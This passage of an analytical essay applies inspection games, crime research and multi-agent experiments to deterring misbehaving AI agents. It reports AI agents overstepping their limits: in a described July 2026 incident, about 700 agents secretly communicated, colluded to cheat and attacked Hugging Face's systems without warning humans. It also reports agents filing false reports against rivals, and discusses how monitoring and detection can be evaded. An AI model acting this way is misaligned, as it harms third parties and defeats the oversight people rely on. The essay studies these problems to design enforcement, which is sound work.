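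von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows what such a commitment can do when inspections are limited. An inspector has a fixed number of them to spread over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count its visits. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as any inspections remain, and only that long. In the example, let enforcers have one inspection for two periods. Von Stengel's formula has them use it in the first period with probability 2/7. The agent waits. If the inspection comes first, it steals 40 units in the second period without risk, and if not, it stays honest because the inspection is certain to come. On average, it still gains about 11 units. Enforcers should therefore keep agents from counting the remaining inspections, or renew the supply before it runs out.

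### Learning how much to monitor

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train the monitor along with the agent it watches. Their model has a solver that may give a persuasive but wrong answer and an auditor that may check it. In its equilibrium, the chance of an audit is the solver's benefit from misbehaving divided by what it loses when caught, which is *g*/*L* again. The solver behaves well with probability

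(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

With a reward of 20, a cost of 2 and no penalty for false alarms, the solver behaves well 90% of the time, as in the first row of the table above. If the auditor loses 5 units for each false alarm, this falls to 72%, because the auditor is more reluctant to check.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that this equilibrium is generally unstable, so learning agents tend not to settle there. They therefore keep changing the rewards. In their experiment, the solver and auditor both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. Training alternated between the two for 80 rounds. Before each round, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those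 that had produced good results while still trying those whose results were less certain.

Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's attempts and refusals combined. Two versions with fixed rewards finished at about 60%, and a solver trained without an auditor finished at 62.2%. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver submitted wrong programs 56.8% of the time, against 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. It also declined far more often than that version and solved fewer problems overall.

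The experiment supports adjusting incentives as agents adapt, but it doesn't give enforcers a value for *d*. It used only one training run per method on a small model. Running the programs showed which ones were wrong, whereas a well-hidden theft may never be discovered. The penalties also worked by changing the model's weights, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent already in use would hold back for fear of an audit. Agarwal and colleagues note that with several auditors, each may leave the work to the others, and suggest rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict.

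### Certainty and severity

Research on human crime mostly supports raising the chance of capture rather than the penalty. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more reliably than longer prison sentences. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences.

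In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) notes that many field studies failed to find less crime where punishments were heavier. The inspection game offers one explanation, which is that heavier punishments lead the authorities to inspect less. By the same logic, Rauhut (2015) predicts in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour, so a city that wants less crime should change what its inspectors gain from a catch. But in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) argue that punishment does deter, because people don't reason through the game as far as the theory supposes. An AI agent that did reason that far might take a newly announced penalty as a sign that inspections were about to become rarer.

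The human evidence is hard to apply to AI agents. Nagin's conclusion is about the certainty of being caught, and he found much less evidence about the chance of conviction or prison afterwards. Arrest is itself unpleasant and shameful for a person, but an AI agent may lose nothing until the sanction is imposed. The tests on language models do little to settle the matter, since none varied the chance and the size of a penalty separately.

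Enforcers still have good reason to improve detection before raising penalties. Better detection deters an agent whether it gives equal weight to the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty or cares more about being caught. It can also stop a theft in progress, which a heavier penalty can't do.

### Deterring an act and preventing it

A detection rate high enough to deter theft by making it unprofitable can still be too low to prevent most attempted thefts. At *d* = 0.41, an agent that calculates correctly won't steal, but one that steals anyway has a 59% chance of going undetected.

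The difference is clear in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which asks how two rival countries could verify an agreement to pause the development of frontier AI. Either country might secretly carry on. The other can respond usefully only within a certain window, *w*, after which the cheat has gained a decisive lead. If monitoring would reveal the cheating at an average rate of *m* findings per month, the probability of detection within the window is

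1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>.

In Gan's main example, a country receives 2.5 units by keeping the agreement, 3.2 by cheating undetected, and 1.0 if the other country catches it and both resume the race. A country therefore gains 0.7 units by cheating undetected, but receives 2.2 less if caught than if undetected. Dividing 0.7 by 2.2 gives a detection threshold of about 32%. With a 12-month window, meeting that threshold requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. This rate is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

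To keep the chance of success below a tolerated level β, monitoring has to satisfy a stricter condition:

*m* ≥ ln(1/β) / *w*.

For β = 5% and the same window, this gives 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times the rate that deterrence requires. The formula doesn't depend on Gan's payoffs, which are illustrative, but it does assume that findings are always true and that each month brings a new chance of detection.

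The same calculation works for the payments agent. If stolen money is beyond recovery after 10 hours and enforcers need 4 hours to freeze an account, monitors have 6 hours to detect the theft. Because enforcers can recover the money when a theft is detected in that time, deterrence again needs a detection rate of only 29%. The last column gives the number of independent monitors required if each catches 10% of thefts in time.

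| Chance that an attempted theft succeeds | Findings per hour, 6-hour window | Findings per hour, 3-hour window | Independent monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (enough to deter) | 0.056 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.77 | 22 |
| 1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 | 2.30 | 66 |

Reducing the chance of success to 1% takes about 14 times as much monitoring as deterrence alone requires. Each further tenfold reduction adds a fixed amount of monitoring, so going from 1% to 0.1% takes only 50% more.

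The lower rate may be good enough for a theft that enforcers can reverse, because they can return the money later and a late sanction still counts against the thief. Neither is true of a death, or of a seizure of power that leaves nobody able to punish the agent. In those cases, a finding after the window has closed adds nothing to *d* and doesn't help the victims.

Some agents will attempt such acts even though the deterrence condition holds. They may underestimate the detection rate, care little about the sanction, or be desperate enough to take the risk. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 agents do so over a year, at different times. If the detection rate is only high enough to deter, about seven succeed. With β at 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still nearly 10%, and β has to fall to 0.1% to reduce that chance to 1%. For irreversible harm, enforcers should therefore derive β from the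 number of attempts they expect and the total risk that people will accept, not from the agent's gain.

Timely detection can also deter the 5,000-unit seizure, which a later sanction could not. If enforcers interrupt the seizure, the agent gets nothing and still loses 100 units. A detection rate above 5,000/5,100, or about 98%, is then enough to deter it.

Shared blind spots limit prevention far more than deterrence. If 2% of breaches are invisible to every monitor, deterrence in the example is hardly affected as long as agents can't tell which breaches those are. But no amount of monitoring can bring β below 2%, because repeated checks miss the same breaches.

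In Gan's example, computing power grows during the pause, so the window shrinks from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A fixed one-year standard is therefore inadequate, because a secret advance that begins after a year and is detected ten months later would meet the standard but be caught too late. Faster AI agents will also shorten the window for theft. Where monitors can't become good enough, enforcers can lengthen the window. A compulsory 24-hour hold on large transfers would extend the payments window from 6 hours to 30 and cut the monitoring needed for any level of β by four-fifths, if the money stays recoverable during the hold. Requiring a person's approval for irreversible acts goes further, because the act can't be completed until somebody has looked at it.

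## Working out how many enforcers are needed

A thief in the running example loses the full 100 units only if every other agent shuts it out. If some agents keep dealing with it, it loses less, and a detection rate that would have deterred it may no longer be high enough. Enforcers also have to finish the cases they open, and a large enough group of defectors can create more cases than they can handle.

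### The enforcers' share

Suppose enforcers account for a share *x* of the payments agent's dealings, and all of them boycott it after a theft. If its other partners carry on as before, it loses *x* × *L* instead of *L*. Defection does not pay when

*d* × *x* × *L* > *g*, or equivalently *x* > *g* / (*d* × *L*).

The last column allows for false punishment, where the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *x* × *L* > *g*.

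| Detection rate | Share needed if *f* = 0 | Share needed if *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | above 0.40 | above 0.42 |
| 0.8 | above 0.50 | above 0.53 |
| 0.5 | above 0.80 | above 0.89 |
| 0.41 | above 0.98 | No share is enough |

Better detection can make up for a smaller boycott, but even if enforcers catch every thief, the boycott must cover 40% of a thief's dealings. If they catch thieves only just often enough for full exclusion to work, nearly everyone must join.

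If only enforcers report the thefts they see, a population with fewer enforcers also detects fewer thefts. If *d* is 0.8 when every agent is an enforcer and falls in proportion to *x*, the condition becomes 0.8 × *x*² × 100 > 40, so *x* has to exceed 0.71 instead of 0.50.

### Counting resources instead of agents

A headcount of enforcers can mislead, because deterrence depends on how much the defector loses. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 agents join the boycott but provide only 30% of the thief's income. At a detection rate of 0.8, the thief expects to lose 24 units, so it still expects to gain from stealing. If 500 agents run the computing that the thief needs for 70% of its income, a boycott by those 500 alone can raise its expected loss to 56 units.

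The share therefore differs from one agent to another. An agent that earns most of its income from a single company outside the boycott loses little when thousands of agents it never deals with boycott it. An agent that owns enough computing power to work alone loses even less. Enforcers should calculate *x* separately for each kind of agent and focus most on the kinds that depend on them least.

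The formula also assumes that a defector can't replace the partners it loses, but it can look for agents that will deal with it despite its record, including other defectors. If it can keep a fraction *h* of its dealings within a circle that ignores the boycott and meets partners at random for the rest, it loses only (1 − *h*) × *x* × *L*. With *d* at 0.8 and *x* at 0.7, a thief with no such circle expects to lose 56 units. Once its circle covers more than about 29% of its dealings, it expects to lose less than the 40 it gains. Each agent that enforcers exclude is also a possible partner for the next one, so a boycott can gradually weaken as more agents are excluded.

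Enforcers can respond by refusing to deal with anyone that trades with an excluded agent. Suppose enforcers provide 40% of the thief's income, neutral agents provide another 40% and defectors provide the rest. At a detection rate of 0.8, the thief loses an average of 32 units if only the enforcers boycott it, which is too little to deter theft. If the neutral agents join, it loses 64. They have good reason to join, since one thief's business is worth far less to them than the 40% of their own income they would risk by trading with it. But enforcers now have to detect forbidden trade as well as theft, and a neutral agent can claim that it didn't know who its partner was.

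### A boycott among learning agents

An early test of a boycott shows that the loss can fall faster than the formula predicts. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to gather apples on a 20-by-20 grid. The agents learned by trial and error which moves earned the most reward. In the first experiment, four of the five agents obeyed a rule against collecting more than three apples at a time, while the fifth collected up to five. The rule protected a shared stock, because a tree died once agents had taken more than five apples from it.

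Sun and colleagues changed the reward used to train the compliant agents, rather than letting agents fine each other. A compliant agent's reward was the number of apples it collected minus *B* times the average number that known defectors collected, where *B*, the boycotting ratio, sets the strength of the boycott. At a ratio of 1, with one defector, keeping an apple from the defector is worth as much to a compliant agent as picking one for itself. The compliant agents boycott defectors by learning to reach the apples first.

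In the second experiment, the defector was also stronger. It could gather five apples in one step, while the others needed two steps. The rule required agents to train with a reward that discouraged greed, but the strong agent ignored the rule. Breaches of this rule were harder to see, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise them from an agent's sequence of rewards. The network was highly accurate and did better with longer sequences. The table gives the average number of apples each agent collected in an episode of 1,000 steps.

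| Boycotting ratio | Compliant (equal agents) | Defector (equal agents) | Compliant (strong defector) | Defector (strong defector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | 795.5 | 1,110.0 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |
| *Everyone complies* | *984.7* | *984.7* | *796.2* | *887.2* |

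Defecting is no longer worthwhile when the defector collects fewer apples than it would have by complying. Among equal agents, this happens at a ratio of 1.0, where the defector gets 891.7 apples instead of 984.7. Against the stronger defector, a ratio of 1.0 is too low and 1.5 is just enough, leaving the defector about 18 apples worse off than if it had complied.

The boycott also reduces the number of apples each compliant agent collects, by 2.7% and 4.2% at these two settings, compared with having a defector and no boycott. At a ratio of 2.0, the losses rise to 6.8% and 11.6%. Sun and colleagues compare the ratio to a tax rate, because a boycott that takes too much from compliant agents may lead some of them to stop complying.

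Their third experiment had ten agents and a boycotting ratio of 2.0. Eight agents always complied, and the other two could each comply or defect. If both complied, each collected 728.1 apples. If only one defected, it collected 481.0, about 247 fewer. But if one had already defected, the deterrent nearly disappeared for the other, which collected 683.1 by complying and 677.8 by defecting, only about 5 fewer.

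One likely reason is that the reward averages over defectors. With two defectors, keeping an apple from one of them lowers the average by only half an apple, so each compliant agent has half as much reason to obstruct either one. Competition also takes time and effort, and an agent can't race two rivals to different trees at once. By contrast, an enforcer can refuse to trade with a hundred thieves as easily as with one, provided that somebody has already identified them.

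Sun and colleagues assumed that at least 80% of agents comply and did not test a smaller share. They left a theoretical lower bound and the effect of detection errors for future work. Their third experiment allows a rough estimate. A lone defector gained 207 apples without a boycott, and a boycott by nine agents took away 454. If the loss shrank in proportion to the number of boycotters, 46% of the other agents would be enough to cancel the gain. The result with two defectors shows that this estimate is too low. With eight boycotters and two targets, the loss fell to 166 apples, whereas a proportional loss would have been about 404. The lower bound therefore depends on how many agents defect at once as well as on how many comply.

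### Acting only when enough others will

If too few agents join a boycott, its members lose trade without deterring anyone. Aligned agents may accept that loss, but they would still do better to use their resources elsewhere. Boyd and colleagues built this into their model of coordinated punishment. Individuals who are willing to punish first signal this to their group, at some loss to themselves. Each then punishes only if the number of others who signalled reaches a threshold. Below that threshold, nobody punishes, so the willing punishers lose only what it took to signal.

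The model also makes punishing cheaper when more individuals join. If one punisher acting alone expects to lose *k*, each of *n* punishers acting together expects to lose

*k* / *n*<sup>*a*</sup>.

In Boyd and colleagues' main case, *a* is 2, so four punishers lose one sixteenth of *k* each, or a quarter of *k* in total, and ten lose a tenth of *k* in total. They justify this falling total on the grounds that a badly outnumbered offender can't do much harm to the people punishing him.

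In groups of 18, a quorum of four punishers secures about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher quorums can achieve. When the benefit of cooperating is four times its cost and group members are slightly related, punishers with a quorum this small can spread from very low numbers. When the benefit is only twice the cost, they have to be fairly common before they can spread. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) disputes this account of how punishment spreads.

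Four out of 18 is 22%, far below the 50% that the boycott formula requires at a detection rate of 0.8. The quorum model needs fewer enforcers because an offender suffers the full loss once enough punishers take part, whereas in a boycott its loss grows with each agent that joins. A small group of enforcers could therefore be enough if a quorum of them could impose a drastic sanction, such as freezing a defector's accounts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky similarly conclude that, when specialised enforcers are effective enough, cooperation holds up best if they alone punish an offender and do so only once. However, a small group with that much power could also use it against people.

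The falling burden per punisher carries over only partly to AI agents. It applies to a sanction that the target can resist, such as a shutdown, but not to the trade that each boycotter gives up, which depends on its own dealings with the thief. Investigation is an intermediate case, since 5,000 enforcers can share the findings of one inquiry, but the inquiry takes the same total work however many of them read it. That fixed total corresponds to *a* = 1, where Boyd and colleagues find that punishers have to be much more common before punishment is stable.

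The signalling stage may be more useful to enforcers than the exact quorum. Aligned agents could register a pledge to join a boycott, which would take effect once pledges covered more than half of the trade in question. Some agents would pledge and then quietly keep trading. Boyd and colleagues call such individuals liars, and keep them out by making the burden of signalling greater than the benefit of lying. A deposit that agents forfeit if they break their pledge would have the same effect.

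### What each unit spent on punishing has to achieve

Enforcers have limited resources, so they need to know how much loss each unit they spend will cause. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* models this with an efficiency ratio, which is the loss a defector suffers per unit the institution spends. At a ratio of 3, which many laboratory games use, enforcers spend about 33 units to take 100 from a thief, compared with 100 units at a ratio of 1.

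How high the ratio must be depends on the gain, the detection rate and what enforcers can afford. If they spend *s* units on each thief they catch, and each unit spent causes *R* units of loss, deterrence requires

*R* > *g* / (*d* × *s*).

Suppose enforcers can spend 50 units on each case. Each unit they spend has to cause more than 1 unit of loss if the detection rate is 0.8, and more than 1.6 if it is 0.5.

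The ratio can get worse as enforcers punish more heavily, as it did in the apple-gathering experiments. At the first boycott strength in the table that deterred the defector, the defector lost about 1.6 apples for each apple the compliant agents gave up in the first experiment, and 1.8 in the second. At a boycotting ratio of 2.0, it lost only 0.9 and 0.7. When the boycotting ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.0 in the second experiment, the four compliant agents together lost another 236 apples, while the defector lost only 10 more.

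Laboratory experiments with people also suggest matching the penalty to the gain. *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* used the snowdrift game, in which each of two players would rather leave a shared job to the other but would do it alone rather than leave it undone. When cooperating cost little compared with its benefit, a higher fine was no better than a lower one at getting punished defectors to cooperate in the next round. When the cost was high, the higher fine worked much better.

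### When defectors outnumber the sanctions

An agent's chance of being punished also depends on how many others offend, because enforcers can handle only so many cases at a time. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control in the United States, calls this swamping. When offences rise, the same punishment capacity has to cover more of them, so each offender is less likely to be punished, which encourages more offences.

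Suppose enforcers in the example have 2,500 units to spend on sanctions in each period, and each unit causes 2 units of loss. Removing one agent, which means proving the case against it and cutting it off from everyone else, then uses 50 units, so enforcers can remove 50 agents per period. They still detect 80% of thefts. The table shows what each thief can expect when others steal in the same period, assuming enforcers choose at random among the thieves they catch.

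| Agents stealing together | Chance of removal for each | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −40 |
| 62 | 80% | −40 |
| 100 | 50% | −10 |
| 125 | 40% | 0 |
| 250 | 20% | +20 |
| 1,000 | 5% | +35 |

Up to 62 thieves, enforcers can remove every one they catch. Above that number, 50 removals have to cover them all. Thieves break even at

removals per period × *L* / *g* = 50 × 100 / 40 = 125.

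Any group of more than 125 agents gains by stealing, even if it makes up less than 2% of the 10,000 agents. The detection rate doesn't appear in this formula. If enforcers detected every thief instead of 80% of them, the break-even number would still be 125, because they would only have more cases that they couldn't finish. A heavier sanction doesn't help either if it uses proportionally more resources. Doubling *L* to 200 would halve the number of removals to 25 and leave the break-even number at 125. Raising that number requires a bigger budget, a sanction that causes more loss per unit spent, or a smaller gain from theft.

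The same population with the same enforcers can therefore settle into either honesty or widespread theft. If each agent expects the others to be honest, an agent that steals loses 40 units on average. If each expects more than 125 others to steal, it does better by stealing too. Enforcers can't tell from a long period without theft how close the population is to widespread theft.

*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) models this kind of tipping. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) gives a two-person version. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. Al chooses first. If only one man breaks the rule, he is sure to pay $15, so obeying is cheaper. If both break it, each has a half chance of punishment and expects to pay $7.50.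 Al can work out that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too, so both break it and the authorities punish one of them every round. If the authorities could punish two people per round, both men would obey and neither would be punished. More capacity can thus lead to less punishment as well as less crime.

Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, show that swamping also affects how heavily to punish lesser offences. In their model, the authorities set their budget in advance and can investigate only one of two people, so they choose whichever looks more suspicious. Suppose a severe crime brings in 60 units, the penalty is 100, and the authorities investigate a lone offender 90% of the time. A lone offender then expects to lose 90, which is more than the crime brings in. If both people commit the crime, each has a 50% chance of being investigated and expects to lose only 50, so the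 crime is worth committing.

During a crime wave, a lighter penalty for moderate crimes gives people who would have committed a severe crime a reason to commit a moderate one instead. Bond and Hagerty prove that, in this state, some reduction in the penalty always does more good than harm. When nobody is offending, a lighter penalty makes the moderate crime more tempting and often does more harm than good. Enforcers among AI agents may therefore want graded penalties most when theft is already widespread.

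### Concentrating the sanctions

If capacity can't grow, enforcers can still change whom they punish first. Suppose the authorities tell Al and Bob that, if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al then obeys regardless of what he expects Bob to do. Bob would now be the only offender if he broke the rule, so he obeys too. Kleiman points out that the argument extends to any number of people, since nobody wants to be the first to offend.

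In the example, enforcers could publish a numbered list of all 10,000 agents and always remove the thief nearest the top. The first agent expects to lose 80 units by stealing, however many others steal, so it complies. The second can work out that the first will comply, and that it would therefore be the one removed if it stole, so it complies too, and so on down the list. In theory, the threat of a single removal could deter every agent.

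This chain of reasoning is fragile because some agents will steal no matter what they expect to happen. Suppose 100 such agents are spread evenly through the list. Enforcers will detect about 80 of them and will have used all 50 removals by about the 6,250th agent. The remaining agents can steal without risk, and more than 3,000 of them might. If enforcers chose at random instead, one more thief would face a nearly 50% chance of removal, which is enough to deter it as long as it expects few others to join in. Enforcers using a priority list therefore need enough capacity to deal with every agent that will defect regardless. The list also works only if agents can follow the argument, and the language models in Teo's games showed little sign of reasoning this way.

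Kleiman and Kilmer's other method, dynamic concentration, needs less reasoning. Suppose 1,000 agents already steal in every period. If enforcers spread 50 removals over all of them, each thief still expects to gain 35 units. Enforcers could instead announce that, for now, they will remove only thieves from a named group of 100. Even if the whole group keeps stealing, each member then has a 50% chance of removal and expects to lose 10 units. Once the group stops, enforcers add another 100 agents while keeping the first group under the same threat. If each group stops within a period, enforcers bring all 1,000 under control in ten periods.

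Meanwhile, the agents outside the named groups go on stealing, and people suffer 4,500 thefts before the last group stops. That may be tolerable when enforcers can recover the money, but not when the offence is irreversible. Enforcers should start with the agents that can do the most harm, or find extra capacity. With just over 400 removals in a single period, they could make theft unprofitable for all 1,000 agents at once and then return to 50. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) reaches the related conclusion that enforcement does more good before an illicit market has grown. If enforcers acted when only 130 agents were stealing, 53 removals would be enough.

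Concentrating enforcement works only if offenders know about it, so Kleiman recommends warning them directly. He cites the HOPE probation programme and a drug crackdown in High Point as evidence that such schemes are feasible. These examples show that people have run this kind of enforcement, but not that it would tip a population of AI agents into compliance. An agent may never learn that it belongs to the named group if enforcers can't reach its memory or if its developer replaces it every week.

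### Mass defection in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents defected together in large numbers when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the case over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. The investigators found that the roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had worked out how to communicate and formed large teams to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few separate escapes.

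*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer that draws on the data, reports that at least 20 of 1,206 agents explicitly questioned whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning humans, but METR looked for evidence that any agent had tried to and found none. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report that puts the number of attackers at 688, says that many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their test and, with few exceptions, joined in anyway.

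Nobody had asked the agents to watch one another or threatened them with sanctions, so this was not a failed boycott. But it does show that agents that stay out of an attack are not necessarily enforcers. About 43% of the 1,206 agents did not join the attack, but as far as the investigators could tell, none of them helped detect it. Estimates of *x* should therefore count only agents that have shown they will report a defector or refuse to deal with one.

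A single warning might have been enough to alert people, and among 1,206 agents even a slight willingness to warn should have produced one. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of warning someone, about 12 would have done so. If the agents were independent, zero warnings would put each agent's chance of warning someone below about 0.25%, with 95% confidence. But they came from the same developer and many read the same messages, so they were probably far from independent. The 20 or so agents that had doubts raised them in their own reasoning, and unless such an agent tells others, the rest can't know that a quorum of objectors might exist. A channel for reporting to people, and practice in using it, could therefore help more than adding many agents that disapprove in silence.

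Enforcers should have enough capacity to handle the largest group of agents that might defect together, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, and agents that can talk to one another can join forces on purpose. If each of the 10,000 agents instead had an independent 0.5% chance of stealing in a given period, about 50 would steal, and the number would almost never reach 125.

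The table gives the number of removals needed for three group sizes. It assumes that the defectors keep dealing with one another and that everyone else boycotts them, so a larger group also means a smaller *x*. Each defector's chance of removal then has to exceed *g* / (*x* × *L*), and the number of removals is that chance times the size of the group.

| Agents defecting together | Share left to boycott | Chance of removal needed | Removals needed per period |
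|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 93% | above 43% | 302 |
| 1,250 | 87.5% | above 46% | 572 |
| 5,700 | 43% | above 93% | 5,303 |

The last row applies the participation rate from the Hugging Face attack, about 57%, to the whole population. At that rate, and with a detection rate of 0.8, no number of removals would deter the theft, because the agents who remain to boycott the thieves provide too little of their income.

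The middle row assumes that the 10,000 agents run on eight models in equal numbers and that all the copies of one model defect. With 40 models and 250 copies of each, enforcers would need 103 removals instead of 572. That reduction depends on each model's agents deciding separately from the rest. If the models share a flaw, or if one model's agents can recruit the others over a message board, the groups would defect together and enforcers would again have to plan for thousands of defectors.

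## Protecting compliant agents from false accusations and retaliation

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 agents in the running example steal in a given period, and enforcers detect 80% of the thieves and wrongly convict 1% of compliant agents. They therefore punish 80 thieves and 99 compliant agents. A 1% error rate leads to this many wrongful punishments because there are 99 compliant agents for every thief.

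Checking the deterrence condition doesn't reveal the problem, because the detection rate minus the false-punishment rate is 0.79, almost twice the 0.40 needed to deter the theft. The share of punished agents who are innocent even grows as deterrence succeeds, as the table shows for the same two rates.

| Agents that steal | Thieves punished | Compliant agents punished | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
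| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 93% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

If 100 agents steal, enforcers have to bring *f* below about 0.09% to ensure that at most a tenth of those they punish are innocent.

False punishments reduce the number of agents left to enforce the norm. If exclusion is permanent and enforcers wrongly exclude 1% of the remaining compliant agents in every period, half will have been excluded after 69 periods. Those who remain account for a smaller share of a thief's dealings, so the thief loses less when they boycott it. A wrongly excluded agent may also start trading with thieves because nobody else will deal with it.

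False convictions also use up sanctioning capacity. Enforcers that can remove only 50 agents per period now have 179 to remove. If they choose at random, each thief's chance of removal drops from 50% to about 22%. Stealing then gains the thief about 18 units on average, instead of losing 10.

A second check can fix most of this. If it confirms the accusations against 90% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent, enforcers are left with 72 thieves and about 5 compliant agents, and with 50 removals a thief again expects to lose about 7 units. But the second checker has to make different mistakes from the first. If it runs on the same model and reads the same log, it may well confirm the accusations against most of the 99 compliant agents.

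### Punishing on unreliable evidence

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, found that people punished more when they were unsure who deserved it. They had 192 participants in Bonn play a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. Players received 20 units a round, and each unit a player contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. Players then saw a figure for what each of the others had contributed, and could spend 1 unit to take 3 from any of them. In some groups, a share of the figures were random numbers.

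| Figures that were correct | Cases in which a player punished | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 17.5% | 16.4 |
| 50% | 25.2% | 11.3 |
| 50%, no punishment allowed | – | 8.8 |

When half the figures were wrong, players punished twice as often as when the figures were correct, though a little more mildly each time. They earned 31.2 units a round, compared with 36.7 when the figures were correct. Players who faced the same errors but couldn't punish earned about 35.3, calculated from the game's payoff formula. Even when only 10% of the figures were wrong, groups were about as well off with punishment as without it.

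Part of the damage came from how players reacted to being punished. For each punishment point received, players who had contributed less than average gave about 0.7 units more in the next round, while those who had contributed at least the average gave about 0.5 units less.

The errors in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) more closely resemble false convictions. The 339 participants played 50 rounds in groups of three, each contributing either all or none of 20 tokens. In the groups with errors, the public record showed 10% of contributions as "no contribution" but always showed real failures to contribute. Some groups could not punish. In others, each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target. In the rest, it took 6, with no limit on the target's total loss.

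| Loss per token spent | Contribution, correct records | Earnings, correct records | Contribution, false records | Earnings, false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 tokens | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 tokens | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When some records were false, ordinary punishment more than doubled contributions but lowered players' earnings. The drop in earnings was statistically significant in the regression but not in a direct comparison of group averages. The heavier punishment raised contributions much further, but players kept using it throughout the game, so earnings were only about the same as without punishment. When the records were correct, players hardly used the heavier punishment after the first few rounds.

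This seems to favour heavy penalties over moderate ones when evidence is poor, but these players could neither hide their conduct nor leave the game. An AI agent may be able to do both, which limits how heavy a useful penalty can be. The reaction of punished contributors also applies only partly to AI agents. By assumption, aligned agents keep following the norm even after being wrongly punished, but an agent that complies only out of self-interest may stop.

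Letting someone other than the victim decide whether to punish may help protect compliant agents. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which one player could take from another and a third party decided whether to punish. How often third parties punished depended on the quality of the evidence, but not on the size of the harm or the sanction.

### False reports by misaligned agents

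Players in these games often punished the wrong person because of errors in the record. An agent can also accuse a competitor of something it knows the competitor didn't do. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested whether AI agents would do this in three simulated environments.

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents wrote posts advertising products, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they preferred.
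- In the chatbot environment, the same numbers of agents competed in pairs to answer a user's request, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake in which the fish regrew between rounds.

Each environment had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Agents could report one another for violations, and an agent removed by the platform earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

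Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents by fine-tuning a language model on bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned marketing, chatbots, fishing or reports. They fine-tuned the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they used prompts instead. One prompt told the bad agents to win at all costs, another added a hint about abusing reports, and a third told them outright to get competitors removed.

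At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, this removed good agents nearly as fast as the fine-tuned bad ones, because the bad agents filed false reports against competitors. One bad agent wrote that it would report another because that agent's post about a speaker might draw customers away. A second model family, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly.

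In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest they did so out of self-interest, since an agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone else, while a rival marketer takes customers whether or not it follows the rules. A norm protecting humans is more like the marketing case, because an agent gains little when another agent follows the norm but may gain a lot when that agent is removed.

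A report counted as false if a language-model judge had found no violation by the reported agent. That judge caught only 76% to 80% of the violations that a more expensive judge found, so some reports counted as false were probably accurate.

### Five ways to handle a report

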